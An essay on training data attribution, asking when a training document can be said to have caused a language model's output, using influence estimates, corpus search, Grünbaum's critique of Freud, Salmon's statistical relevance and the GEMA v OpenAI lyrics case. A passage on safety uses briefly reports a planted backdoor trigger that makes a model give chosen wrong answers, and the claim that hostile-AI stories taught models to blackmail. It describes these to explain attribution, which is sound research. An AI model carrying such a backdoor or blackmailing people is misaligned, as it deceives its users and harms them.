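# Criteria for inferring that a training example caused a model's output

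## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer produces it by training, an automatic procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the text of a very large collection of documents, called the corpus. Large models have billions of weights. The trained program computes each output from the weights and the user's prompt, without using the corpus. So when an output resembles something in the corpus, people can't look up in the model which document it came from. They have to infer the link, and they can be wrong.

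Training data attribution is any method that assigns training examples a share of responsibility for a model's behaviour. A training example is one item of training data, such as a document, a passage or a labelled image.

Suppose a user asks a model when the fictional town of Dunmarrow was founded, and the model outputs "Dunmarrow was founded in 1847." Someone searches the corpus and finds a page by the local history society that gives the same date. The search establishes only that the corpus contains a page with that date. The page may have caused the answer, as it seems to have, but showing that it did takes further steps.

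### How a document can affect an answer at all

During training, the model processes a document as a sequence of tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, so a lower probability means a higher loss. Suppose the model reaches "Dunmarrow was founded in" on the history society's page and gives "1847" a probability of 2%, treating the year as a single token. The loss there is −ln 0.02, about 3.9. At 3% it would be about 3.5.

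The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, which records how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Training moves every weight a short distance the other way. It does so for a batch of examples at a time:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{n \in \text{batch}} \nabla \ell_n(\theta_t)$$

θ stands for the weights, t the step, η the step size, B the number of examples in the batch, and ℓₙ the loss on example n. If the page occurs once in the corpus and training goes through the corpus once, the page's whole direct contribution to the model is one term in one of these sums.

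What that term does to the later answer is a matter of direction. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, write out the first-order effect of a small step on example k upon any smooth quantity m that one cares about, such as the log-probability of "1847" after the user's question:

$$\Delta m \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla m,\ \nabla \ell_k \rangle$$

The step makes the answer more probable if the weight change that raises the probability of the page also raises that of the answer, and less probable if the two directions conflict. The formula doesn't require the example to mention Dunmarrow. A page about another town with the same founding year runs through many of the same weights, and so does a railway timetable. Almost every example therefore has some effect on almost every output, usually a tiny one, so asking whether a document affected the answer is nearly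 trivial unless one also asks how much and compared with what.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) observed these nudges in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed training OLMo, a model whose intermediate versions and training data are public, and inserted passages about invented things, such as a "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times word for word at intervals of 100 steps, some appeared ten times in varied wording, and some appeared only once. After each step, they measured the log-probability of the key phrase in test sentences. It rose soon after every exposure, then fell as training continued on other text. The increase was largest for a sentence copied from the passage, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest for a sentence that combined several facts. Identical repeats produced larger increases than reworded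 ones, but those increases also faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two groups were at a similar level.

This is about as direct a view of one document's effect on a model as possible, and it depends on the facts being invented. No other text in the corpus could have supplied Zorgon, so the passage is the only plausible explanation for a jump in the log-probability of "Zorgon's leadership" right after it was added. The date on Dunmarrow's page, by contrast, may also appear in a gazetteer or a genealogy forum. And because the effect of an exposure fades, a page used early in training may have little effect by the end. Counting how often a fact appears is not enough to support the inference either. *LMEnt* (2025), a study of how models acquire facts during training, concludes that a fact's frequency does not by itself determine whether a model learns or forgets it.

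Chance also affects training, because the weights start at random values and the examples arrive in a shuffled order. The random seed, a number that the developer feeds to the random-number generator, typically fixes both, so a different seed gives a different model from the same corpus. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat a training run as a single draw from a distribution of possible models, which the corpus determines. The seed seems to matter less for the influence of whole domains of text than for that of single examples. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares runs of a small model that differ only in starting weights or only in data order, and finds that the broad pattern of which domains contribute at which stage holds under both changes, with order perhaps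 mattering a little more. But according to *f-INE* (2025), estimates of the same example's influence are inconsistent from seed to seed.

To answer a question, the trained model supplies only probabilities for the next token, say 60% for "1847" and 15% for "1851", and the program running it usually picks a token at random in proportion to them. The same question may therefore produce a different date the next time, even though the training hasn't changed.

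### Four questions about one page

With that machinery in view, "the answer came from this page" breaks up into at least four claims.

1. Does the document contain the answer?
2. Does it resemble the answer?
3. Do documents of this kind raise the rate of the answer?
4. Did this document cause this answer?

Searching a source's text shows whether it contains the answer. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) define an exact-match test that returns 1 if the relevant stretch of output occurs word for word in the source and 0 otherwise. For the stretch "1847", the test also returns 1 on a farm report that mentions 1847 sheep. The source need not even be in the training data, since a plaque that the council put up last week can contain the date. Worledge and colleagues call sources corroborative if they support an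 output, and contributive if they are training sources that influenced the model to produce it. They complain, fairly, that the field uses "attribution" for both.

Resemblance varies in degree and kind. A verbatim match is a run of identical words in the document and the output. A thematic match is a shared subject, motif or attitude without shared wording, as with a reminiscence about Dunmarrow's first settlers that gives no year. Both are relations between two texts, and a reader can establish them without knowing whether a model trained on either.

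The other two questions are about causes, and reading the two texts cannot settle them. Whether such pages raise the rate of "1847" depends on how models answer when trained with and without them. Whether this page caused this answer is a narrower question. Perhaps pages from history societies make models better at founding dates in general, but this model learned Dunmarrow's date from the genealogy forum, or never learned it and guessed a common founding year for towns in the region.

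### Generic and singular claims

Philosophers have long drawn that last contrast, as one between generic and singular causal claims. A generic claim relates one kind of thing to another, as in "Drowsy driving causes crashes". A singular claim relates one particular thing to one particular event, as in "The drought caused the famine". Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022). "Pages like this raise the rate of this answer" is therefore a generic claim, and "This page caused this answer" is a singular one. Philosophers often use the terms "type" and "token" instead, which would be confusing here because a token is also a piece of text.

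Philosophers disagree about whether singular or generic causal claims are more basic. Some take generic claims to be generalisations over singular ones. Others, following Hume and Mill, hold that a singular claim is true partly because a general regularity covers it. Ellery Eells analysed the two separately. The examples used in this dispute matter more here, because they show that inferring one kind of claim from the other can fail in either direction. Suppose someone reaches for a cigarette, knocks over the ink and stains the carpet. The reaching caused the stain, yet reaching for cigarettes does not in general cause stains. Conversely, drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, though nobody has ever died of it. *Causal Factors, Inference and Explanation*, a philosophical paper on the two kinds of claim, gives the case closest to the Dunmarrow page, in which a man's smoking may have raised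 his risk of a heart attack while something else caused the attack he had.

Any claim about rates needs a set of cases in which to count. For a causal claim, this set is the reference class, within which one compares how often an effect occurs with and without its supposed cause. Hajek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that an event's probability can change with how it is classified. Causal claims have the same problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* reports Eells's view that a generic causal claim holds only relative to a population, since the same factor can promote an effect in one part of a population and hinder it in another.

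For Dunmarrow, a usable reference class needs several models, some trained with such pages and some without. A thousand answers sampled from the one finished model would not be enough, because that model trained on the page, so the class would have no cases without it. Defining the class also means choosing the size of the models, the wording of the questions and what else stays in the corpus. As an invented example, the pages might raise the rate of "1847" from 1% to 40% where the corpus has no other source for the date, and from 95% to 96% where an encyclopedia article also gives it. Both figures could be right, because the effect of the pages depends on the reference class.

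### Counterfactuals and behaviour measures

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had something been different, such as that the model would not have output "1847" had the page not been in the corpus. To make this claim precise, one must specify what replaces the page. The encyclopedia's entry on the metaphysics of causation discusses Paul, who smokes a pack a day. His smoking seems to be a cause of his lung cancer when the alternative is not smoking, but not when the alternative is two packs a day. Similarly, the page may matter a great deal compared with a page that gives 1851 and hardly at all compared with an empty slot. One must also decide whether the imagined training run keeps the old seed or draws a new one. With a new seed, as in the framework of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, each side of the comparison is a distribution of models, so the counterfactual gives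 a shift in probabilities rather than a yes or no.

The remaining choice is the behaviour measure, the number that stands for the output being explained. For Dunmarrow, it could be the log-probability of "1847", the average loss over the whole sentence, or the share of sampled answers that give the year. The choice matters because an average over the whole sentence mostly reflects how well the model predicts "was founded in", which it could have learned from many other texts.

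Li and colleagues tested how much the choice matters. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, further on science questions, having planted some examples with wrong answers and others with explanations that did not match the question. Then they asked several attribution methods to find the planted examples, and scored the rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the behaviour measure was the model's score for the answer token, or that score's lead over the next-best choice, the methods scored between 0.64 and 0.94 at finding the wrong answers. When it was the loss on the explanation, they scored between 0.11 and 0.13. For the mismatched explanations the preference flipped; one method got 0.596 with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer's lead. The model and data were the same throughout, so a different list of culprits can simply mean a different question. (Finding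 planted examples is an easier thing to check than the effect of removing an ordinary one, so the scores themselves may not carry over to a real corpus.)

### Who needs the answer

Developers want to know which training examples caused an output so that they can debug their models. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on data with deliberately wrong labels. Removing the tenth of the data that one attribution method ranked as most harmful, then retraining, raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. Safety researchers want to trace harmful behaviour to its source. Li and colleagues also planted a backdoor, a trigger that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer in certain contexts. The attack worked on 80.9% of the relevant prompts, and on only about 5% after they removed the top-ranked tenth of the examples. Both results concern groups of examples, which is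 enough for a developer who can delete the whole group. The claim that stories about hostile AI taught models to blackmail is also about a group, though a much vaguer one.

Credit and copyright are harder because the dispute may be about one author's text and one output. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, list compensation for creative work and plagiarism detection among the uses of attribution, and *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) adds auditing and data pricing. Worledge and colleagues suggest that a case of memorization might require both that the training source matches the output exactly and that it was highly influential in producing it. If the history society wanted payment for its page, it could easily show the match but would struggle to show the influence. A user who only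 wants to know whether 1847 is correct needs neither and can check a reliable source, whether or not the model trained on it.

### Four views of what would justify the claim

People who say that an output came from a document rely, often tacitly, on one of four views.

- Resemblance between a training document and an output is evidence that the document influenced the output.
- A cause must change how often its effect occurs, a requirement that the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pressed against inferences from likeness alone.
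- The influence of a training example is the difference between what a model does after training with it and what it would do after training without it, a difference that influence functions estimate without retraining.
- A cause of a single output need only have contributed to it, even if the output would have occurred anyway.

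## The view that resemblance is evidence of influence

People inferred causes from resemblance long before language models existed. For example, Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, attributed his patients' symptoms to earlier events that shared a theme with them. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether he was justified in doing so, and much of that argument also applies to training data.

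### The Rat Man

Freud published the case of Ernst Lanzer, known as the Rat Man, in 1909. During his army service Lanzer had heard of a punishment in which rats bore into a criminal's anus. He became obsessed with the thought that this would happen to the woman he later married and to his father, who had been dead for years. Grünbaum, in *The Hermeneutic Versus the Scientific Conception of Psychoanalysis* (2012), sets out how Freud got from there to a cause:

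1. At the age of three or four, Lanzer bit someone, probably his nurse, and his father beat him for it.
2. The beating left him with a lasting, unconscious hatred of his father.
3. The hatred produced an unconscious wish that his father would suffer the rat punishment.
4. Lanzer could not accept this wish, so he repressed it, and it came back as a conscious fear of the thing he wished for.

Grünbaum grants, for the sake of argument, that the father beat the boy and that the son hated him. But the hatred alone doesn't explain the obsession with rats, since plenty of sons hate their fathers without thinking about rats. Freud's only link between the hatred and this particular obsession is a resemblance between rats, which people punish for biting, and the little boy, whose father punished him for biting.

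The inference has some merit. An obsession with rats is odd, and hatred of a father doesn't explain why the obsession is with rats, whereas an early episode of biting and punishment at least accounts for that detail. People reason the same way when they find a peculiar motif from a model's output in a training document.

### Explaining people by what they want

Several philosophers have defended Freud by arguing that he only extended the everyday habit of inferring motives from behavior. For example, anyone who sees a woman walk to the kitchen and pour herself a glass of water concludes, without a controlled comparison, that she wanted a drink.

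In *Patterns of Interpretation*, Jim Hopkins explains why the fit between a motive and an action is evidence that the motive caused the action. We describe a desire with the sentence that would be true if the desire were satisfied. A woman desires that she get a drink and, if all goes well, she gets a drink. The same words describe the cause and its effect, so when we match their contents, we also match a cause with its effect. If the explanation is right, her desire should also stop once she has had the drink and knows it.

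Hopkins then applies this to dreams. When Freud had eaten anchovies, he was liable to dream that he was drinking cool water, and he would wake up thirsty. Hopkins takes the shared content of the desire and the dream as good reason to think that the thirst caused the dream. The example is persuasive, but partly because Freud tended to have the dream after salty food, which already gives a rough comparison of how often it occurred with and without the supposed cause.

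Thomas Nagel and Grünbaum debated this in The New York Review of Books in August 1994. Grünbaum demanded the same kind of evidence for common-sense psychology as for Freud's theories. To know that insults anger people, he wrote, we need evidence that the incidence of anger differs between people who have been insulted and people who haven't. Nagel answered that a list of such laws wouldn't help much in understanding a person. He said that we mostly understand an action by fitting it into the person's beliefs, aims and preferences as a whole, and that "interpretation reveals causation" because human beings are that kind of system. He argued that prediction and control have confirmed this method in endless simple cases, so we may also trust it in a case that happens only once. The two disagreed about what counts as evidence of a cause, since Nagel accepted that the causes found this way must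 make a difference in exactly Grünbaum's sense.

Nagel's example was an elderly man who fell asleep whenever stock-market reports came on the radio. A psychiatrist suggested that this expressed difficult feelings about his father, and the man then recalled that his father, more than fifty years earlier, had told him to listen to such reports. He was also ambivalent about his inherited wealth. To Nagel these facts fit together like pieces of a jigsaw. Grünbaum objected that the man might simply have been bored, that the psychiatrist's remark might have created the frame of mind it claimed to uncover, and that Nagel didn't report whether the man stopped falling asleep. (Boredom seems hard to dismiss, given what stock-market reports are like.)

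Richard Wollheim, another defender of Freud, asked how anyone tests common-sense psychology, and Nagel thought this question counted against Grünbaum. But Wollheim based his own case on clinical testing, not intuition. He held that analysts can test a hypothesis about the Rat Man's obsessions during treatment if they assume some general principles, such as how symptoms form, that somebody will hopefully test outside the clinic eventually. In *Does Freudian Theory Resolve "The Paradoxes of Irrationality"?*, Grünbaum treats this as a concession, which it appears to be.

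The most serious charge against Grünbaum is that he asks for too much evidence. Hopkins (1992) argues in *Psychoanalysis Interpretation and Science* that taking critiques like his seriously would leave us with no commonsense understanding of mind and language. Grünbaum's best reply is that everyday motives have independent support. If someone works overtime because they want economic security, they probably also save money and talk about the mortgage. The repressed wishes Freud inferred often have little support beyond their fit with the symptom. Lacewing (2012) argues in *Inferring Motives in Psychology and Psychoanalysis* that Hopkins defeats Grünbaum's objection as Grünbaum stated it, but that Hopkins's method still can't justify the particular inferences Grünbaum was attacking.

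Resemblance is therefore evidence of influence when there is an independently confirmed reason to expect a cause to share its content with its effect. Training provides such a reason for exact wording. Chang and colleagues found that training on a document raises the probability of its own sentences more than that of paraphrases. The case for themes is weaker. Whether a gloomy story about a robot makes a model more likely to write about other gloomy robots depends on how the model generalises, which nobody can tell by reading the story.

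### How much a match is worth

Defenders of resemblance don't have to claim that a match proves influence. They can say that it raises the odds, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount:

$$\frac{P(\text{influence}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{no influence}\mid\text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{influence})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{no influence})}\times\frac{P(\text{influence})}{P(\text{no influence})}$$

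The first fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the match is if the document influenced the output with how probable it is if the document didn't. If the ratio is 1, the match is not evidence either way. The last fraction is the prior odds, the odds of influence before considering the match. "Influence" has to mean a substantial effect here, since nearly every training example has a tiny one. Even Grünbaum accepts a footprint as evidence of a foot, since wind hardly ever makes that shape, which is a judgement about the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

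In an example with invented numbers, an output shares forty consecutive words with a blog post. A model the post had not influenced would produce each of those words, given the ones before it, with a probability of 0.3, so it would produce all forty with a probability of 0.3⁴⁰, or about 1.2 × 10⁻²¹. A model the post had influenced would reproduce the passage with a probability of 1 in 100. The likelihood ratio is then about 8 × 10¹⁸. The prior odds of influence should be very low, because somebody found the post by searching through a billion documents. But even if they are one to a billion, the match raises them to about eight billion to one.

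Now suppose that 200 other pages in the corpus contain the same forty words, because the passage is a popular recipe. A model could have learned the recipe from those pages without any influence from the blog post. It might reproduce the passage with a probability of 1.00% if the post influenced it and 0.99% if not, a ratio of 1.01. The match is as long as before and rules out coincidence as firmly, but it gives almost no reason to single out the blog post. Showing that a match is "too long to be chance" doesn't rule out the possibility that the model learned the passage from another page.

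A shared theme is weak evidence of influence. Suppose a user asks for a story about a robot, the model writes one in which the robot turns on its maker, and a novel in the corpus has the same plot. Suppose also that the model would choose this plot 30% of the time without the novel's influence and 33% of the time with it. The likelihood ratio is 0.33/0.30, or 1.1, so prior odds of 1 to 1,000 become 1.1 to 1,000. Even if the novel's influence made the plot certain, the ratio would be only about 3.3.

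One reply is that a good thematic match combines several details. Suppose the robot turns on its maker in a lighthouse, on the maker's birthday, after reading a railway timetable aloud. If each of these four details appears independently in one uninfluenced story in ten, all four appear together in one in 10,000, and the ratio could be as high as 10,000. This calculation puts numbers on Nagel's jigsaw analogy, and it is probably the best argument for inferring influence from themes.

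In practice, a combination of shared details is usually weaker evidence than that. Details such as lighthouses and storms tend to occur together, so multiplying their probabilities makes the combination seem rarer than it is. Interpreters also often choose the theme after they have seen both texts. Suppose that any of a hundred different likenesses would have satisfied them, and that each has an independent 2% chance of occurring without influence. The probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, so the likelihood ratio can't be more than about 1.15. Grünbaum makes this complaint when he says that it is fairly easy to weave thematic affinities between almost any two experiences. The problem is worse with a training corpus, which offers far more possible matches than the childhood experiences Freud could choose from.

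A theme can still be decent evidence that a whole genre influenced the output. If the model would write the rebellion plot 30% of the time after training on such stories and 2% of the time after training without them, the ratio for the genre is 15, even though the ratio for any one novel is close to 1. But the 2% is made up, and reading more novels won't reveal the real figure.

### Shared traits and shared mistakes

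Biologists have the same problem when they infer common descent from likeness. Grünbaum borrows a distinction from Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, between ancestral traits, which a group of species inherited from a distant ancestor, and derived traits, which arose later in a particular branch. According to Sober, a match in derived traits can be cogent evidence of shared descent, given other information, but a match in ancestral traits is not. For example, humans and lizards both have five digits on each limb and horses have one, yet humans are more closely related to horses. Five digits is the older arrangement, which many lineages have kept. Humans and horses share a newer trait, hair.

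Shared mistakes in texts are often evidence of a common source, as shared derived traits are in biology. If two students give the same bizarre wrong answer in an exam, the examiner has reason to suspect copying. The same right answer wouldn't be evidence of copying, because the students could have learned it anywhere. Suppose the history society's page about Dunmarrow misprints 1847 as 1874, and no other document in the corpus does. If the model outputs "1874" in 20% of its answers with the page's influence and 0.1% without it, that output has a likelihood ratio of 200. The correct date, "1847", might have a probability of 60% with the influence of a page that states it and 55% without, which is a ratio of about 1.1.

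Even when a page and an output share a mistake, the output may not have come from that page, because both can derive from a common source. Similarly, in biology, a shared derived trait is evidence that two species have a common ancestor, but it doesn't show that either descended from the other. If a genealogy forum also gave 1874, the society and the forum might both have copied an inaccurate pamphlet, and the model might have learned the date from the forum. Searching the corpus for other copies of the mistake would help people who have access to it check for this.

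### Copying in court

Copyright law has had to turn this kind of reasoning into a procedure. Hardly anyone witnesses copying, so American courts let a plaintiff prove it indirectly, by access plus probative similarity. The plaintiff shows that the defendant had an opportunity to see the work, and that the two works are alike in ways that independent creation would not easily explain. In Bayesian terms, access raises the prior odds and probative similarity is a high likelihood ratio. Shared mistakes count for a lot. In *Feist v. Rural*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1991, a telephone company had planted fictitious entries in its directory, and four of them turned up in a rival's. (The rival won anyway, because copyright doesn't protect bare facts. Whether someone copied and whether they infringed are separate questions.)

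When the supposed copier is a model, access means that the work was in the training corpus. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German society that manages music rights sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training. In response to simple requests for the words of a named song, ChatGPT output large parts of the lyrics almost verbatim. OpenAI argued that its models store no specific texts and only reflect statistical patterns from the whole dataset.

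LG München I ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025. An editor's headnote to its *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) states that a court can establish memorisation by comparing the original work with the output of a simple prompt. The prompt's simplicity matters because a user who pastes in half the song supplies much of the matching text. PwC's *LG München* reports that the court ruled out chance as the cause of the reproduction because the lyrics were so long and complex. Some outputs also contained invented lines, mostly at the beginning or end, but Mondaq notes that the court still considered the originals identifiable.

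The inference from the match to the training data seems sound, and OpenAI's point about statistical patterns doesn't really conflict with it. If a model learned the patterns that produce a song from copies of that song, then the song influenced it. The court only had to exclude chance, because GEMA's claim concerned the song and not any particular copy. Popular lyrics presumably appear on many websites, and CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* reports the court's view that repetition in the training data may be one reason for memorisation. The court's reasoning wouldn't help a website that wanted payment because *its* copy had caused the output.

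OpenAI has appealed the ruling, and *GEMA v. OpenAI*, an entry in an online case tracker, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), the company maintains that its models keep no retrievable copies of their training data. That claim bears on whether memorisation legally counts as reproduction, but it has little effect on the evidence that the lyrics influenced the outputs.

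### Searching the whole corpus

A court can compare nine songs with a few outputs by hand. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) automated the comparison for a corpus of trillions of tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes the steps. The program splits the output into tokens. Starting at each token that begins a word, it finds the longest run of text that also occurs in the corpus. To do this it uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. It then trims the runs so that they don't cut words in half, and discards any run that lies inside a longer one.

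The survey's example is a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, for which the matches include "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". The survey describes the result as identifying and attributing memorised content, which overstates what matches like these show. The model must have got the birth date from somewhere, so the match is fair evidence that it learned the date from *some* text about her. But any biography of Dion is likely to give the date in much the same words, so the ratio for any particular page is close to 1. Liu and colleagues themselves caution against reading the matched documents as causes of the output.

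The absence of a long match is weak evidence too. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name broke the match. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, this left only short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. OLMoTrace trailed a rival method by 29.7 to 45.3 points on a 100-point scale that rewards ranking the true source near the top. It did better only on 7-token snippets, which rarely contain a changed name. So if a model copied a whole function from one file and changed the names, a verbatim search could fail to identify that file.

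Some tests of attribution methods assume that resemblance indicates influence. *TRAK* (2023), which introduces a method of training data attribution, describes a benchmark for tracing facts to their sources. The benchmark's designers train a model further on a set of abstracts and select the facts that it gets right only afterwards, which is good evidence that the abstracts as a whole made a difference. But the benchmark then scores an attribution method by whether it retrieves the abstracts that state the same fact, so a method would score lower if it correctly identified an abstract that doesn't state the fact as the cause.

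## The view that a cause must change how often its effect occurs

Grünbaum didn't only object to inferences from resemblance. In *The Hermeneutic Versus the Scientific Conception of Psychoanalysis* he also states a condition that every causal claim has to meet. Let X be the supposed cause, Y its supposed effect, and C the reference class. X is causally relevant to Y in C only if X divides C into two subclasses, the cases with X and the cases without X, in which Y has a different incidence. In symbols:

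$$P(Y\mid X, C)\neq P(Y\mid \text{not-}X, C)$$

The partition requirement is that X divides class C into two subclasses in which Y occurs at different rates. A claim that X is causally relevant to Y fails this requirement if Y is equally common in both subclasses, or if X doesn't divide the class at all, as when every case in C has X. The rates can differ in either direction, so a vaccine is causally relevant to measles even though it makes measles rarer.

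Grünbaum argues that a motive is a kind of cause, against philosophers such as Karl Jaspers and Paul Ricoeur, who held that psychoanalysis uncovers meanings and that Freud was confused to think he had found causes. For Grünbaum, evidence that an unconscious wish produced a symptom has to be of the same kind as evidence that a drug overdose killed someone. He adds that a claim of causal relevance needn't presuppose a causal law, so the lack of strict laws in psychology doesn't exempt psychoanalysis from this requirement.

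His simplest example is a footprint on a beach. It is good evidence that somebody walked there because people who walk on beaches regularly leave footprints, and wind hardly ever makes that shape. Nobody could learn these frequencies by studying how well the print matches a shoe.

### Two dreams about houses

Grünbaum then compares two dreams. In the first, which he made up, a woman called Agnes visits Fallingwater, the house that Frank Lloyd Wright designed in Pennsylvania, and that night dreams of a house just like it, down to fine details of the interior. She had never seen a picture of Fallingwater or heard of it before that day, and she had never dreamt of such a house. With invented counts for all her nights up to and including that one, the comparison looks like this:

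| Agnes's nights | Number of nights | Dreams of a house like Fallingwater | Incidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a day at Fallingwater | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| After any other day | 9,999 | 0 | 0% |

One night is a poor basis for estimating how often a visit leads to such a dream, and most visitors may well dream of something else. The inference depends on the bottom row. If Agnes had no such dream in 9,999 nights, her chance of having one on an ordinary night is probably below about 0.03%. It would then be a remarkable coincidence if she had the dream on the night of the visit for reasons unrelated to the visit.

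The other dream is Grünbaum's own. He lives in a city, sees houses every day, and last night dreamt of a house. Again the counts are invented:

| Grünbaum's nights | Number of nights | Dreams of a house | Incidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a day on which he saw a house | 10,000 | 600 | 6% |
| After a day on which he saw no house | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The dreamer sees houses on the day before a dream whether or not he then dreams of one, so his days can't be divided into those when he saw a house and those when he didn't. Grünbaum concludes that it would be a mistake to attribute a dream about a house to the houses seen the day before, and that the shared theme is a "happenstance".

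That conclusion seems too strong. An empty row leaves nothing to compare, so it can't show that the rates are equal. Suppose he spent 100 days at sea and dreamt of a house after only one of them. That would be some reason to think that seeing houses by day contributes to his dreams. His tables of city nights support only the weaker claim that they provide no evidence of such a contribution. He can reply that causal relevance is always relative to a class, and that within this class seeing a house makes no difference. But then "not causally relevant" doesn't mean that the match was a coincidence.

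A close match between a dream and the previous day's experience doesn't guarantee that the experience was causally relevant. Grünbaum gives the example of a woman who sees her husband every day of their marriage and sometimes dreams of him exactly as he is. There are no days without him to compare, so her having been with him the day before fails the requirement, just as the houses do. The vagueness of "a house" as a theme is therefore not the only reason the house dream fails. Agnes's case differs because it includes thousands of nights on which the supposed cause was absent.

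Grünbaum says that it is always fallacious to infer a causal link from a shared theme alone, but that further facts can make the inference a good one, as they do for Agnes. He accepts that two mental events can be linked by both theme and cause. He faults Freud for treating the theme as if it established the cause, in the Rat Man's case and in many lesser ones. For example, Freud traced one patient's piercing pains between the eyebrows to a "piercing" look her grandmother had given her in childhood. To support this, he would have needed some reason to think that such pains are more common in people who have been given such looks, and presumably almost everyone has been given one.

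### Necessary conditions and the choice of a reference class

An obvious objection to what Grünbaum says about his house dream is that he would never dream of houses if he had never seen one. He agrees that seeing a house at some time may be necessary for dreaming of one, but denies that a necessary condition has to be causally relevant. Breathing is necessary for being paranoid, since only living people can be paranoid and they all have to breathe. But if a woman asks a psychiatrist why her husband is paranoid, "because he breathes" doesn't answer her question. Every living person breathes, so breathing doesn't divide living people into two groups whose rates of paranoia could differ.

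The phrase "within the class of living people" is essential to this argument. If the class also included the dead, breathing would pass the test, because the dead have no paranoia at all. Grünbaum makes a similar concession about houses. In the class of all human beings, some of whom may never see a house, seeing one may be at least statistically relevant to dreaming of one. Suppose that people who live among houses dream of them on 6% of nights, and people who have only ever lived in tents on 0.2%. The same factor that failed the requirement in one man's nights then meets it in the wider class. (He adds, sensibly, that even this wouldn't have to mean that it is a cause. People who live in tents differ from city dwellers in many other ways.)

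So the requirement can't be applied until someone has chosen a class. The choice isn't entirely arbitrary, because the question usually suggests one. The wife wants to know why her husband is paranoid when other living men are not, so the class is living men.

### Statistical relevance

Nancy Cartwright, in *How Can We Know What Made the Ratman Sick?*, notes that Grünbaum refers to the philosopher Wesley Salmon for a defence of the requirement. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, was attacking Carl Hempel's influential account, on which to explain an event is to give an argument that it was to be expected. Salmon gave examples of arguments that fit this account but explain nothing. One attributes John Jones's recovery from a cold within a week to vitamin C, since nearly everyone who takes it recovers that quickly. Another says he avoided pregnancy because he regularly took his wife's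 contraceptive pills, since every man who does so avoids pregnancy. Both outcomes were just as much to be expected without the vitamin C or the contraceptives. Salmon adds that citing psychoanalysis doesn't explain a neurotic patient's improvement until we know how many such patients improve without it.

Salmon therefore replaced high probability with a difference in probability. A partition of a class is a set of subclasses that don't overlap and that together include every member. A property C is statistically relevant to B within a class A if and only if

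$$P(B\mid A, C)\neq P(B\mid A)$$

This condition compares the cases that have C with the whole class, whereas Grünbaum compares them with the cases that lack C. The two conditions are equivalent if some cases have C and others lack it. The effect's rate in the whole class is then a weighted average of its rates in the two subclasses, so it differs from the rate among cases with C exactly when the two subclasses have different rates.

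Salmon calls a reference class homogeneous for B if there is no way, even in principle, to divide it into parts with different rates of B without already knowing which members have B. Estimating whether a man will be alive in ten years requires knowing his age, his health and whether he works as a steeplejack, because survival rates differ with each of these. Once the class has been divided by every such factor, dividing it further by eye colour or car registration doesn't change the survival rate. Salmon's rule is to place an event in the broadest homogeneous class it belongs to, because a narrower one would only discard data. The outcome can still be uncertain within a homogeneous class. According to the physics he relies on, atoms of uranium-238 form a homogeneous class for decay, even though some decay within a given period and others don't.

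This requirement also separates relevant necessary conditions from irrelevant ones. Being born is necessary for a boy to become a delinquent, but it is irrelevant to which boys do, because every boy was born. Untreated latent syphilis is relevant to paresis because only some people have it, and nobody else develops paresis. Salmon therefore counts the syphilis as an explanation of paresis, even though it causes the disease in only a small percentage of patients.

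He applies the same idea to a dream. After a frustrating day spent reviewing a book that contained an example about barking dogs, he dreamt that a pack of barking dogs was chasing him. In Freudian theory, the dream fulfilled his wish to escape from the problem. Salmon says that on this theory the wish is relevant because such a dream is much more probable after such a day than on nights in general. That is the right kind of claim, although he doesn't supply any counts. (The book's author was called Barker.)

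### Screening off

Grünbaum's requirement is only a necessary condition, so it doesn't imply that any difference in frequency indicates a cause. In the usual counterexample, storms are much more common after a barometer's reading drops, but the barometer doesn't cause them. A fall in atmospheric pressure causes both the drop and the storms.

Suppose that, over 1,000 days, the pressure falls on 100. The barometer registers 90 of these falls and misses 10. It also drops on 20 of the other 900 days because it is faulty. The storms come out as follows:

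| | Barometer drops | Barometer doesn't drop |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure falls | 72 storms in 90 days (80%) | 8 storms in 10 days (80%) |
| Pressure doesn't fall | 1 storm in 20 days (5%) | 44 storms in 880 days (5%) |
| All days | 73 storms in 110 days (66%) | 52 storms in 890 days (6%) |

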